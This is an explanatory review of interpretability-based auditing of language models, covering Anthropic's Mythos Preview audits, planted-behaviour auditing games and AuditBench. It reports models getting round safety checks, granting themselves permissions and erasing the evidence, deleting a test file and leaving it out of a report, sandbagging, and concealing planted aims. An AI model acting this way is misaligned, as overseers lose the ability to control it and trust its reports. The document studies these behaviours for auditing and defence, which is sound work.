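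The small model's behaviour was also hard to measure. At the highest strength, one automated judge classed 48% of the 2B model's answers as coherent and harmful, but a second judge, which checks whether an answer completes the harmful request, put the figure at 1%. The two judges' figures for the 9B model were closer, at 22% and 17%. Most of the apparent effect in the 2B model was therefore probably an artefact of the first judge.

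At 27 billion parameters, the features had a clear advantage in coherence, with about 98% of answers remaining coherent, compared with 88% for the weakest setting of the single direction and 16% for the next weakest. They had no such advantage at 2 or 9 billion. The 27B comparison was not matched, however, because even the weakest single-direction setting changed the stream more than twice as much as the features did. The researchers also ran the 27B model in a compressed form that scored only 12% on arithmetic before any intervention, so they left out its ability scores. It is therefore unknown whether the features avoid the losses at 27B that were seen at 2B.

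The choice of baseline matters as much as model size. The comparisons above applied the single direction at every layer but the features at only one. For the 9B model, Luo and colleagues also tested the direction at the same single layer as the features. In that test, the features changed the model's behaviour less than the direction did, and at the highest strength they lowered general-knowledge scores by 2 percentage points more and arithmetic scores by 12 points more. Luo and colleagues did not repeat this fairer comparison on the other models, so the features' advantage at 27 billion parameters could shrink or reverse in the same way.

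Raising the refusal features to make the 9B model safer also had worse side effects than adding the single direction. Reducing compliance with harmful requests to 30% lowered the model's arithmetic score by 19 percentage points with the features and by 3 with the direction. At the strongest matched setting, the model scored 4% on arithmetic with the features and 68% with the direction.

Luo and colleagues warn against testing feature interventions on small models and assuming that the results carry over to large ones. Their evidence supports this for arithmetic losses between 2 billion parameters and 8 or 9 billion, where the difference is large and appears in two model families. However, the evidence includes only one 2B model and does not show at what size the losses become small. It also covers only the effects of changing features. An auditor who only reads features in a 2B model does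 not disturb its arithmetic, and these results give no reason to think that the model lacks the concepts.

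## Auditing Claude Mythos Preview with its own features

Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoder features to audit its own models. One of the most detailed public examples is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks, and this one has 32 pages on the model's internal activity, much of it recorded while the model cheated, broke rules or hid what it had done. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected partners for defensive security work.

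The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet mostly showed which passages activate a feature and what happens when researchers increase its activation. In the Mythos Preview audit, features activated while the model worked through long tasks with real tools, without anyone having asked it to misbehave.

### The dictionary and the other tools

Anthropic trained the dictionary on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from post-training, the fine-tuning that makes the model an assistant. The description of the method doesn't include the dictionary's width, so we can't use the frequency rule to work out which concepts the dictionary probably lacks.

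The team also used two tools that don't need a dictionary. The first was a set of contrast vectors for emotions, personality traits and the idea of being in a test. Like the sycophancy direction for Phi-3 Mini, each is a difference in average activation. The second, an activation verbalizer, is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that the team had trained to describe the activation at a single token in words. Its descriptions can include made-up details, so the team relied on a concept only when it came up repeatedly, preferably at several tokens.

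### Screening training transcripts

Anthropic used features to choose which of the many transcripts from post-training to examine. The team started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline wrote pairs of examples with and without each concept and found features that distinguished them. The team also added features it had noticed while reading transcripts.

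For each feature $i$ and each sampled transcript $\tau$, the team took the feature's highest strength on any token:

$$M_i(\tau) = \max_{t \in \tau} f_i(x_t)$$

It flagged the transcript if this value reached the top 1% of values on a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

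The sorting is essential because each feature flags about 1% of any transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if all of them are innocent. Fifty features that did this independently would flag about 40%. Long transcripts also have more chances to reach a high maximum. If every token were equally likely to cross the threshold, a feature would flag nearly 10% of innocent transcripts ten times as long as those in the calibration set. A feature can also miss a common bad behavior. If 5% of the calibration transcripts contain the behavior and it produces the highest values, the threshold falls within the values for those transcripts, and the feature flags only about a fifth of them.

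In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched files for the criteria used to score it. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired as it got around the limits of its tools. In a third, which is harder to judge, the model emptied files because a bug in the exercise had left it without a tool for deleting them, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

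Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the screening had found, but it never used the strength of the features' activations as a training signal. This was probably wise, because such training might have taught the model to suppress the features without changing its behaviour. Anthropic gives no figures with its examples for how often a flag led to something worrying, or how many bad episodes the screening missed.

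### Two cover-ups

Anthropic examined two transcripts in which early versions of the model concealed what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. In the other, it accidentally found an answer it had been told not to look up, used it, and presented its result in a way that hid this.

In the first episode, features for backdoors and malware were active while the model planned, and features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active while it covered its tracks. The model wrote an innocent reason for the cleanup, which Anthropic concedes was technically plausible. The features and the verbalizer both pointed to concealment, so in this case the internal evidence helped answer a question that the text left open.

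In the second episode, the features changed as the situation did.

| What the model was doing | Features that fired |
|---|---|
| Running the search that turned up the answer by accident | None of concern |
| Noticing that it had the answer | Cheating, having privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Explaining that this had been unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
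| Presenting its result | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The first row is a useful control, because the worrying features were inactive during a real accident and activated when the model began to exploit it, but this is only one transcript. The model discussed in its written reasoning how to make the result look plausible, so the last features may have been responding to those words, and anyone who read the reasoning could have caught the cover-up without using the features. Anthropic doesn't report removing any of these features to see whether the concealment would stop. It has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

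A related episode shows that a feature's name is a poor guide to motive. An automatic safety check blocked something the model had tried to do. The model agreed that the block was right and then planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the plan's text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features registered the circumvention of a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

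### Features whose effect reverses with strength

Mythos Preview also complicates the usual reading of steering experiments, because raising a feature can reduce the behavior that accompanies it. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model kept searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic raised the feature moderately, the model searched less because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Lowering the feature also reduced the searching, but then the model didn't consider that approach and worked on the task by ordinary means.

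Anthropic reports, without showing the data, that in some other settings a moderate increase made the bad action more common, while at higher strengths the model mostly refused. It attributes this to the feature representing both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it, so that a moderate increase makes the idea more available and a larger one also triggers the model's tendency to refuse.

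A simple model makes the reversal easy to see. Let $c(s)$ be the chance that the model considers the bad action when the feature has strength $s$, and $r(s)$ the chance that it then refuses. The rate of bad actions is

$$R(s) = c(s)\,\bigl(1 - r(s)\bigr)$$

Suppose the model considers the action 40% of the time and never refuses when the feature is at normal strength, so $R$ is 40%. A small increase in strength raises $c$ to 70% and $r$ to 10%, and $R$ rises to 63%. A large increase raises both $c$ and $r$ to 90%, and $R$ falls to 9%. Lowering the feature's strength cuts $c$ to 5%, so $R$ is 5%. An auditor who tried only the two extremes would see similar results and miss the peak between them.

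Anthropic's further evidence for the negative judgement is weaker. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature. That is far higher than expected for random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but each of those vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also tend to point in similar directions, so the ten matches provide little more evidence than one would.

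The result matters for small models because researchers have often tested their features at only a few strengths. It also means the same feature could behave differently in a model with no tendency to refuse. In a base model of two billion parameters, for instance, raising a risky-code feature might always increase risky code. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the small model has a different kind of feature, when the rest of the model has learned to use the feature differently.

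Emotion and persona vectors steered the model more reliably than dictionary features did. The team took transcripts that led to destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete, cut them off just before the action, and let the model continue many times under different kinds of steering. The three groups with reliable effects all consisted of emotion or persona vectors. Raising peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Raising frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering toward personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Computing these vectors requires only contrasting examples and access to activations, so outside researchers can run the same kind of test on open models.

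### Effects that changed during post-training

To investigate where the bad behaviour came from, Anthropic also cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating at tasks and overeagerness had increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained model had written the openings, which may already have made misbehaviour more likely.

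The team could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed over the course of post-training, and the team found no clear relation between a feature's effect and how much its activity had shifted. To see why that is a problem, suppose a feature contributes $g_i f_i$ to some behaviour, where $f_i$ is its strength and $g_i$ is the effect of each unit of strength. The change over training is

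$$g_i' f_i' - g_i f_i$$

where the primes mark the values afterwards. If the strength rises from 2 to 3 while $g_i$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the feature fires 50% more strongly and contributes 40% less. A comparison of strengths alone would point the wrong way.

OpenAI found the toxic persona in GPT-4o by starting with such a comparison and then steering the model with the candidate features. But the comparison spanned only a short fine-tuning, which changes a model much less than frontier post-training does. Some of the instability in Mythos Preview might also come from the dictionary, since Anthropic trained it on one snapshot and its directions may fit others less well.

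Searching the training data worked better in some cases. The team searched it for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour. Outside auditors of open models can rarely do this, because most developers release the weights without the post-training data.

### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being in a test on 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, mostly without mentioning it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness. For these figures, the team used the verbalizer instead of sparse features, applying it to the token just before each of the model's replies. A language model then checked the verbalizer's descriptions and the replies themselves for signs of a test. The team had already removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned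 evaluation or monitoring.

For comparison, the team ran the same check on 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company. Seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%, had such signs. The lower rate suggests that the verbalizer was not inventing tests at random. But it may be more likely to describe any dramatic scene as a test, and the audits contain far more of these, such as threatened shutdowns and users trying to buy weapons material. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate in high-stakes real use could be higher than in coding.

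The share also depends on the unit counted. When the team counted separate conversations within the audits, 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness and the rest showed at least some.

As a second measure, the team built a probe direction from prompts that did and did not describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Researchers have used the same kind of probe to compare evaluation awareness across open models of different sizes. If it works poorly in Mythos Preview, a low score in a small model is weak evidence that the model can't recognise a test.

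To see whether the awareness affected behaviour, the team suppressed three contrast vectors, for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Random control vectors had smaller or no significant effects. The team ran this test on an earlier version of the model, with a slightly different set of scenarios.

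#### A missing feature in a frontier model

In one training episode, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its fix had broken and didn't mention the deletion in its report. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions concerned a grader and whether the model would lose marks for the deletion. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It suspects that its dictionary may have been too small to learn one.

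So an auditor with full access to a frontier model faced the same question as someone with a small open one, which is whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder just lacks a feature for it. Anthropic's answer is plausible, but it relies on the verbalizer, a tool that describes activations. The instructions had told the model that most of its reward would come from passing tests, and the verbalizer may have elaborated on that. A probe for grader awareness, trained and tested on other episodes, would be a more independent check. Since no such feature was found in Mythos Preview either, finding none in a small model would not distinguish the two.

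### Later Claude models and other companies

Anthropic repeated the screening for Claude Opus 4.7. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic again interpreted internal evidence as a sign that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), which is less reliable than the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments that invited grader hacking contained hidden awareness of grading. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work and did not change the code.

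By September, Anthropic had moved its analysis of model internals into a chapter on how far readers can rely on the rest of the assessment. The analysis takes up about four pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The audit still used internal evidence, but more as a check on the behavioural tests.

The newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that their system card keeps a section on model internals and adds material on "goal-guarding". For each audit transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews the model's activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects a state, such as awareness of a test, to something the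 model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed evaluation awareness by this measure, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 7.6% figure from April counts turns, while the later 43% counts whole transcripts, and the tools and thresholds also differ, so the difference should not be read as a rise. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

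Outsiders have measured part of that effect without access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test using a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. While checking other runs, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. An outside auditor can find a lie like that but can't see which features were active when the model told it.

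Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from a Norwegian research institute, assesses how transparent and verifiable the June card is and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google. Public accounts of either company using sparse features in release audits are hard to find. The interpretability company Goodfire uses probes instead of sparse features. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently enough for real-time monitoring.

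### The feature or the occasion

The features that fired in Mythos Preview cover subjects already on the 2024 list for Sonnet, which included unsafe code, backdoors, secrecy and lying about one's actions. But they fired in new situations, where the model met an obstacle during a long task, found a forbidden way around it, and sometimes hid the result. A model that loses track of a short role-play, as the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 often seems to, never gets that far, so any concealment features it might have get no chance to fire on its own conduct.

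Anthropic didn't compare models of different sizes, and it doesn't expect that most of the problems found in the screening are unique to Mythos Preview. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that the features appear only at that scale, though the conduct might. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

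Such occasions are also rare. Anthropic found that working around safety checks and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a researcher who collected 1,000 completions would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. An academic group with one small model usually can't wait for such cases to appear, as a company with a large stream of internal use can.

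Researchers could test for the feature in a small model without waiting for that model to misbehave. A transformer's activations depend only on the tokens in its context, regardless of who wrote them. Researchers could therefore take transcripts in which a larger open model breaks a rule and hides it, match them with transcripts of honest work, and feed both to the small model as if they were its own turns. If a probe or a feature separates the two sets, even on transcripts without telltale words such as "suspicious", then the small model represents the concept but had not been in a situation that activated it.

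That would still not establish what role the feature plays. To test this, researchers could cut the transcripts off just before the rule-breaking step, as Anthropic did, and have the small model continue them many times. They would lower the feature in some runs, raise it slightly or strongly in others, and use random features as a control. If the small model almost never takes the rule-breaking step, the informative test would be whether raising the feature slightly makes that step more common.

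## Audits of open models with planted hidden behaviour

Auditors of a real model have no complete list of its problems to check their findings against. Anthropic's screening of Mythos Preview found many troubling episodes, but nobody knows how many it missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this problem as one of two major challenges for audits. To get around it, one group of researchers trains a known hidden behaviour into a model, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can then score the auditors and compare their tools, because it knows what they should have found.

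Researchers have released many of these models, so outsiders can repeat the tests. But most of them follow a design from an experiment on a closed production model.

### A hidden aim in Claude 3.5 Haiku

AI companies often fine-tune assistants with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores replies by imitating human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant that knew about these mistakes could aim for high scores instead of good replies. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku this aim. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to avoid admitting this when questioned.

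The remaining five errors were used to test whether the model had learned a general aim or only how to exploit the other 47. The model began to exploit these five too, although that part of the training had never rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in its prompt, and it followed the supposed preferences of reward models more than those of mathematicians or academic reviewers.

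Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, in which the invented documents made up 0.01% of the pretraining text. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the fictional errors. In a prefilled reply, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues.

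| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse features | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse features | Features and prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse features | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Not discovered | More than 14 | More than 70 |

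Team 1's time is an unfair measure of how efficient sparse features are, because the team was formed on the basis of its speed. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with features. On the first day, one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team had woken up, so the organisers made that person Team 1. The rest of the original team also had features and took longer than the team without them.

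Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure may not apply to outside auditors of open models, who usually have the weights but not the data. No team worked under those conditions, and all three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents in the training data.

### What the features contributed

Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the strongest features. After almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded most strongly to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues at first took this as a case of features revealing knowledge the model was hiding. They later used the same sentence to search the training data with a small open model that compares texts by meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. That search does not use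 the audited model, so the feature may also have been responding just to text about AI behaviour.

Other tests gave better evidence that the features were useful. When the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a reply with an inappropriate chocolate recipe, text search usually failed to find the documents, but the features could still lead to them. Marks and colleagues also looked at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In a dictionary of a million features, 83 were active on that token in more than 90% of ordinary chats, and two of those concerned reward-model errors. An auditor could read through all 83 in an afternoon. But the team thought to check that token only after noticing one of these features, so a blind auditor might not have checked it.

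The dictionary was also unusually well suited to the task because its training text included the invented documents. If most tokens in those documents concern reward models, the topic has a frequency of about $10^{-4}$. With a million alive features, $pA$ is about 100, so by the frequency rule the dictionary almost certainly had features for the topic. An auditor using a public dictionary trained on general text would not have this advantage.

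Steering was harder to interpret because raising the activation of a feature for reward-model errors sometimes made the model less likely to exploit an error, and the team did not understand why. Ranking the features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, worked better.

### The open version and its training stages

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data. They first trained the model on the invented documents, then trained it to prefer replies that exploit the errors. Finally, they used adversarial training to make it prefer replies that conceal the aim under questioning over replies that confess it. After that, prefilled replies and other prompting tricks almost never revealed the aim.

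The team then tried a public dictionary that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 strongest features on the assistant token, one was active where the model exploited an error, such as by adding needless decimals, recommending films or urging users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, including machine learning. The researchers already knew the model's hidden aim when they picked this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor. An auditor who did not know the aim and read the feature's strongest examples in ordinary chats would probably have thought it was about technical subjects.

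An independent follow-up used the same dictionary to compare 3,573 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt, with one reply concealing the aim and the other confessing it. Of the 65,536 features tested, 43 were significantly stronger on the concealing replies after correction for multiple testing. One responds to stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another to replies that praise the question and then avoid answering it. These features track the style of evasive answers, which a reader can see without access to the model's activity.

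The follow-up also ran the replies through the original Llama, which had no aim to conceal, and through the model after each stage of training. For each of four features, the table shows the average strength on concealing replies minus the average strength on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After learning to exploit errors | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
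| Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Praise followed by evasion | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Number 33404 | About 0 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Number 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The model's size, the dictionary and the replies were the same throughout, so the changes must come from training. The stock-phrase feature supports the follow-up's main conclusion, that some concealment features appear only after adversarial training. The praise feature fits less well, because the original Llama already showed half of the final difference. The first stage of training removed this difference, and adversarial training brought it back at twice the size. The replies came from the adversarial training data, so the last column may partly reflect the model having trained on those texts.

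Training changed which texts activate these features, but it did not create the features, which were all in Goodfire's dictionary before the experiment began. This change alone can confuse a comparison between a large model and a small one. Suppose a company has trained its production model heavily against probing questions, and an open 8-billion-parameter model has had little such training. If a feature responds to evasive replies in the first model but not in the second, training alone could explain the difference.

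### Secrets in Gemma 2 9B

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also planted secrets in a small model. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each version gives hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

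The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts. The logit lens converts the activity in a middle layer directly into scores for the next token.

| Method | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | Not tested |
| Prefilled reply after a few turns of the game | 70% | Not tested |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
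| Sparse features | 35% | 55% |

The dictionary had only about 16,000 features, probably too few to cover all ordinary nouns, so some of the failures may be due to gaps in the dictionary. The logit lens needs no dictionary and found more of the words with five guesses, but it is especially suited to single-token secrets.

In the group's second study that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used harder secrets. They trained Gemma 2 9B to tailor its advice to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender, and Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. Auditor models with 4 or 8 billion parameters then tried to guess the secrets. Sparse features generally improved their guesses. Features from the models before fine-tuning mostly didn't, which is good evidence that the useful information came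 from the planted secrets. Prefilling the models' replies worked better still, with success rates above 90% for both of these secrets.

The features were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activity may not reflect it. An auditor therefore learns little from seeing no relevant feature during a refusal. The features have more opportunity to activate on ordinary questions whose answers depend on the secret.

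An earlier draft of this study also shows that planting a secret can make auditing tools look better than they are. The researchers had fine-tuned the guessing-game and gender models only on examples related to the secret, which biased the models' internal activity towards it everywhere. As a result, methods that read this activity did unrealistically well on the guessing game. For the final version, the team added ten times as many unrelated chats to the training data.

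### AuditBench and its 56 models

Tests on one or two planted behaviours can easily favour one tool. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of adversarial training. One kind only shows the model replies that conceal the behaviour well, and a tougher kind also penalises confessions. Combining these options gave 56 models.

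The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it had at most one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue, and it didn't need access to the audited model's internal activity.

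Sparse features gave little benefit on any type of model. This may be partly because the tool collected features on 50 generic prompts, where a feature tied to Russian interests might never have activated. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

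The best result with features came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. If features made no difference, an improvement this large would occur by chance in a little under 1% of such comparisons, so one such case among 56 models is not very surprising. However, the transcripts make a real effect more likely, because the features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

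The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder adversarial training, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the tougher adversarial training. Both groups had the same model size and 14 behaviours. Someone comparing a small model trained the first way with a large one trained the second way could have concluded that hidden behaviour is much harder to find in large models.

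AuditBench can't measure the effect of size because its main results come from a single base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on Qwen3 14B, but even that is larger than most of the models in this debate. A natural next step would be to plant the same behaviours in all five sizes of Gemma 3 and search for them with the matching dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. Planting would also solve a problem in the SmolLM2 experiments, where the model hardly ever lied coherently. Researchers could confirm that each size shows the behaviour before testing whether its features reveal it.

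### Hits, false alarms and natural deception

Planted behaviours are good for measuring how often a tool finds a known target. Measuring false alarms also requires auditing some models with nothing planted in them, which AuditBench does not do. An agent that makes nine wrong accusations and one right one scores a full success. False alarms could be common. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained to commit, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

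A modest rate of false alarms matters a lot when hidden problems are rare. Let $q$ be the share of models with a hidden problem, $h$ the tool's hit rate and $a$ its false alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)\,a}$$

Suppose 5% of models have a problem and the tool has AuditBench's best hit rate, 58%. About 23% of its alarms would be real if its false alarm rate were 10%, and about 75% if it were 1%.

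*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for this purpose. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed, so the auditors could produce false positives.

Success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises by itself. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easy to read, but a company's full training process may leave much more diffuse ones. In the Haiku experiment, documents stated the model's aim outright, whereas a real aim might never be stated in the training data. AuditBench uses varied training methods, so it depends less on any one method, but all of its models are still narrow fine-tunes. A tool that fails on them would probably struggle with a subtler natural case, though adversarial training may make planted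 behaviours harder to find than natural ones.

Audits of models with planted behaviour also can't establish which concepts a frontier model represents. If researchers train a small model to conceal something and then find a concealment feature, they have shown that a model of that size can have one, but not that the model had it before that training or that a frontier model uses a similar one.

### Predicting a larger model's answers

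An auditor with only a small model could try using it to predict a larger one's behaviour. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 2 in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They had the chat-tuned 9-billion-parameter model answer factual questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and ran the same questions through the 2-billion-parameter model. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the small model's features whether the large model's answer would be right.

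When the prompt included the correct background passage, the predictions had an F1 score above 80%. The small model's features did nearly as well as the large model's own, and sometimes better. Replacing the passage with a misleading one lowered the score by about 20%.

Gallifant and colleagues present using a small model's features to predict a larger model's behaviour as a promising way to oversee larger models. But they predicted only whether an answer was correct, and a question's difficulty is partly visible in the question itself. For example, a small model's features can reflect that a question concerns an obscure person without containing any information about the larger model. The experiment's reported baseline uses raw activations. A comparison with a classifier trained only on the question's text would show how much the features add.

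The method also needs labelled examples of the large model's behaviour, so it can predict when a known problem will recur but can't discover an unknown one. An auditor has to examine the larger model to discover that someone trained it to favour chocolate, because nothing in the 2-billion-parameter model could reveal this.

### Open models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Outside auditors can now audit large open models as well as small ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 744 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai at first withheld the weights because of the model's hacking ability. They are now available on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*.

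GLM-5.3 also shows a behaviour that no researcher planted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training, even though nothing in the task mentioned training. For example, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers noticed this while reviewing transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety organisation.

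In the examples, the model appeared to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman found the reasoning by reading what the model wrote, without examining its internal activity. Access to the weights would let auditors check whether something similar happens when the model writes nothing about it.

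#### The cost of a dictionary

Sparse features would be one way to check, but it is unclear whether anyone has published a dictionary for GLM-5.3. The main public dictionary for a large open model in these auditing studies is Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 features, which is probably too few to cover rare concepts.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a wider one would cost. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. A dictionary with $F$ features on a stream of $D$ dimensions has about $2DF$ weights. Training it on $T$ tokens from a model with $N$ parameters therefore takes about

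$$C \approx T\,(2N + 12DF)$$

operations. Llama 3.3 70B has a stream of 8,192 dimensions. For a million features and 40 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used for its largest GPT-4 dictionary, $C$ is about $10^{22}$. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a realistic speed for one Nvidia H100 chip, that would take roughly 7,000 chip-hours. For a model with 744 billion parameters, all in use on every token, and a stream of the same width, it would be about 44,000. Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which would lower the figure.

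This covers one layer and excludes failed attempts. Many academic groups could still meet the first figure, and a government institute could meet the second. Running such a large model requires many chips at once, which may be a bigger obstacle than training the dictionary.

#### Steering and probes without a dictionary

Some tests on large open models don't need a sparse autoencoder. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the UK AI Security Institute repeated one of Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5. Vectors meant to suppress awareness of being tested changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, but so did vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book was placed. Steering experiments on GLM-5.3 should therefore include meaningful but irrelevant vectors among the controls, because random vectors, like those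 in Anthropic's test on Mythos Preview, may be too weak a comparison.

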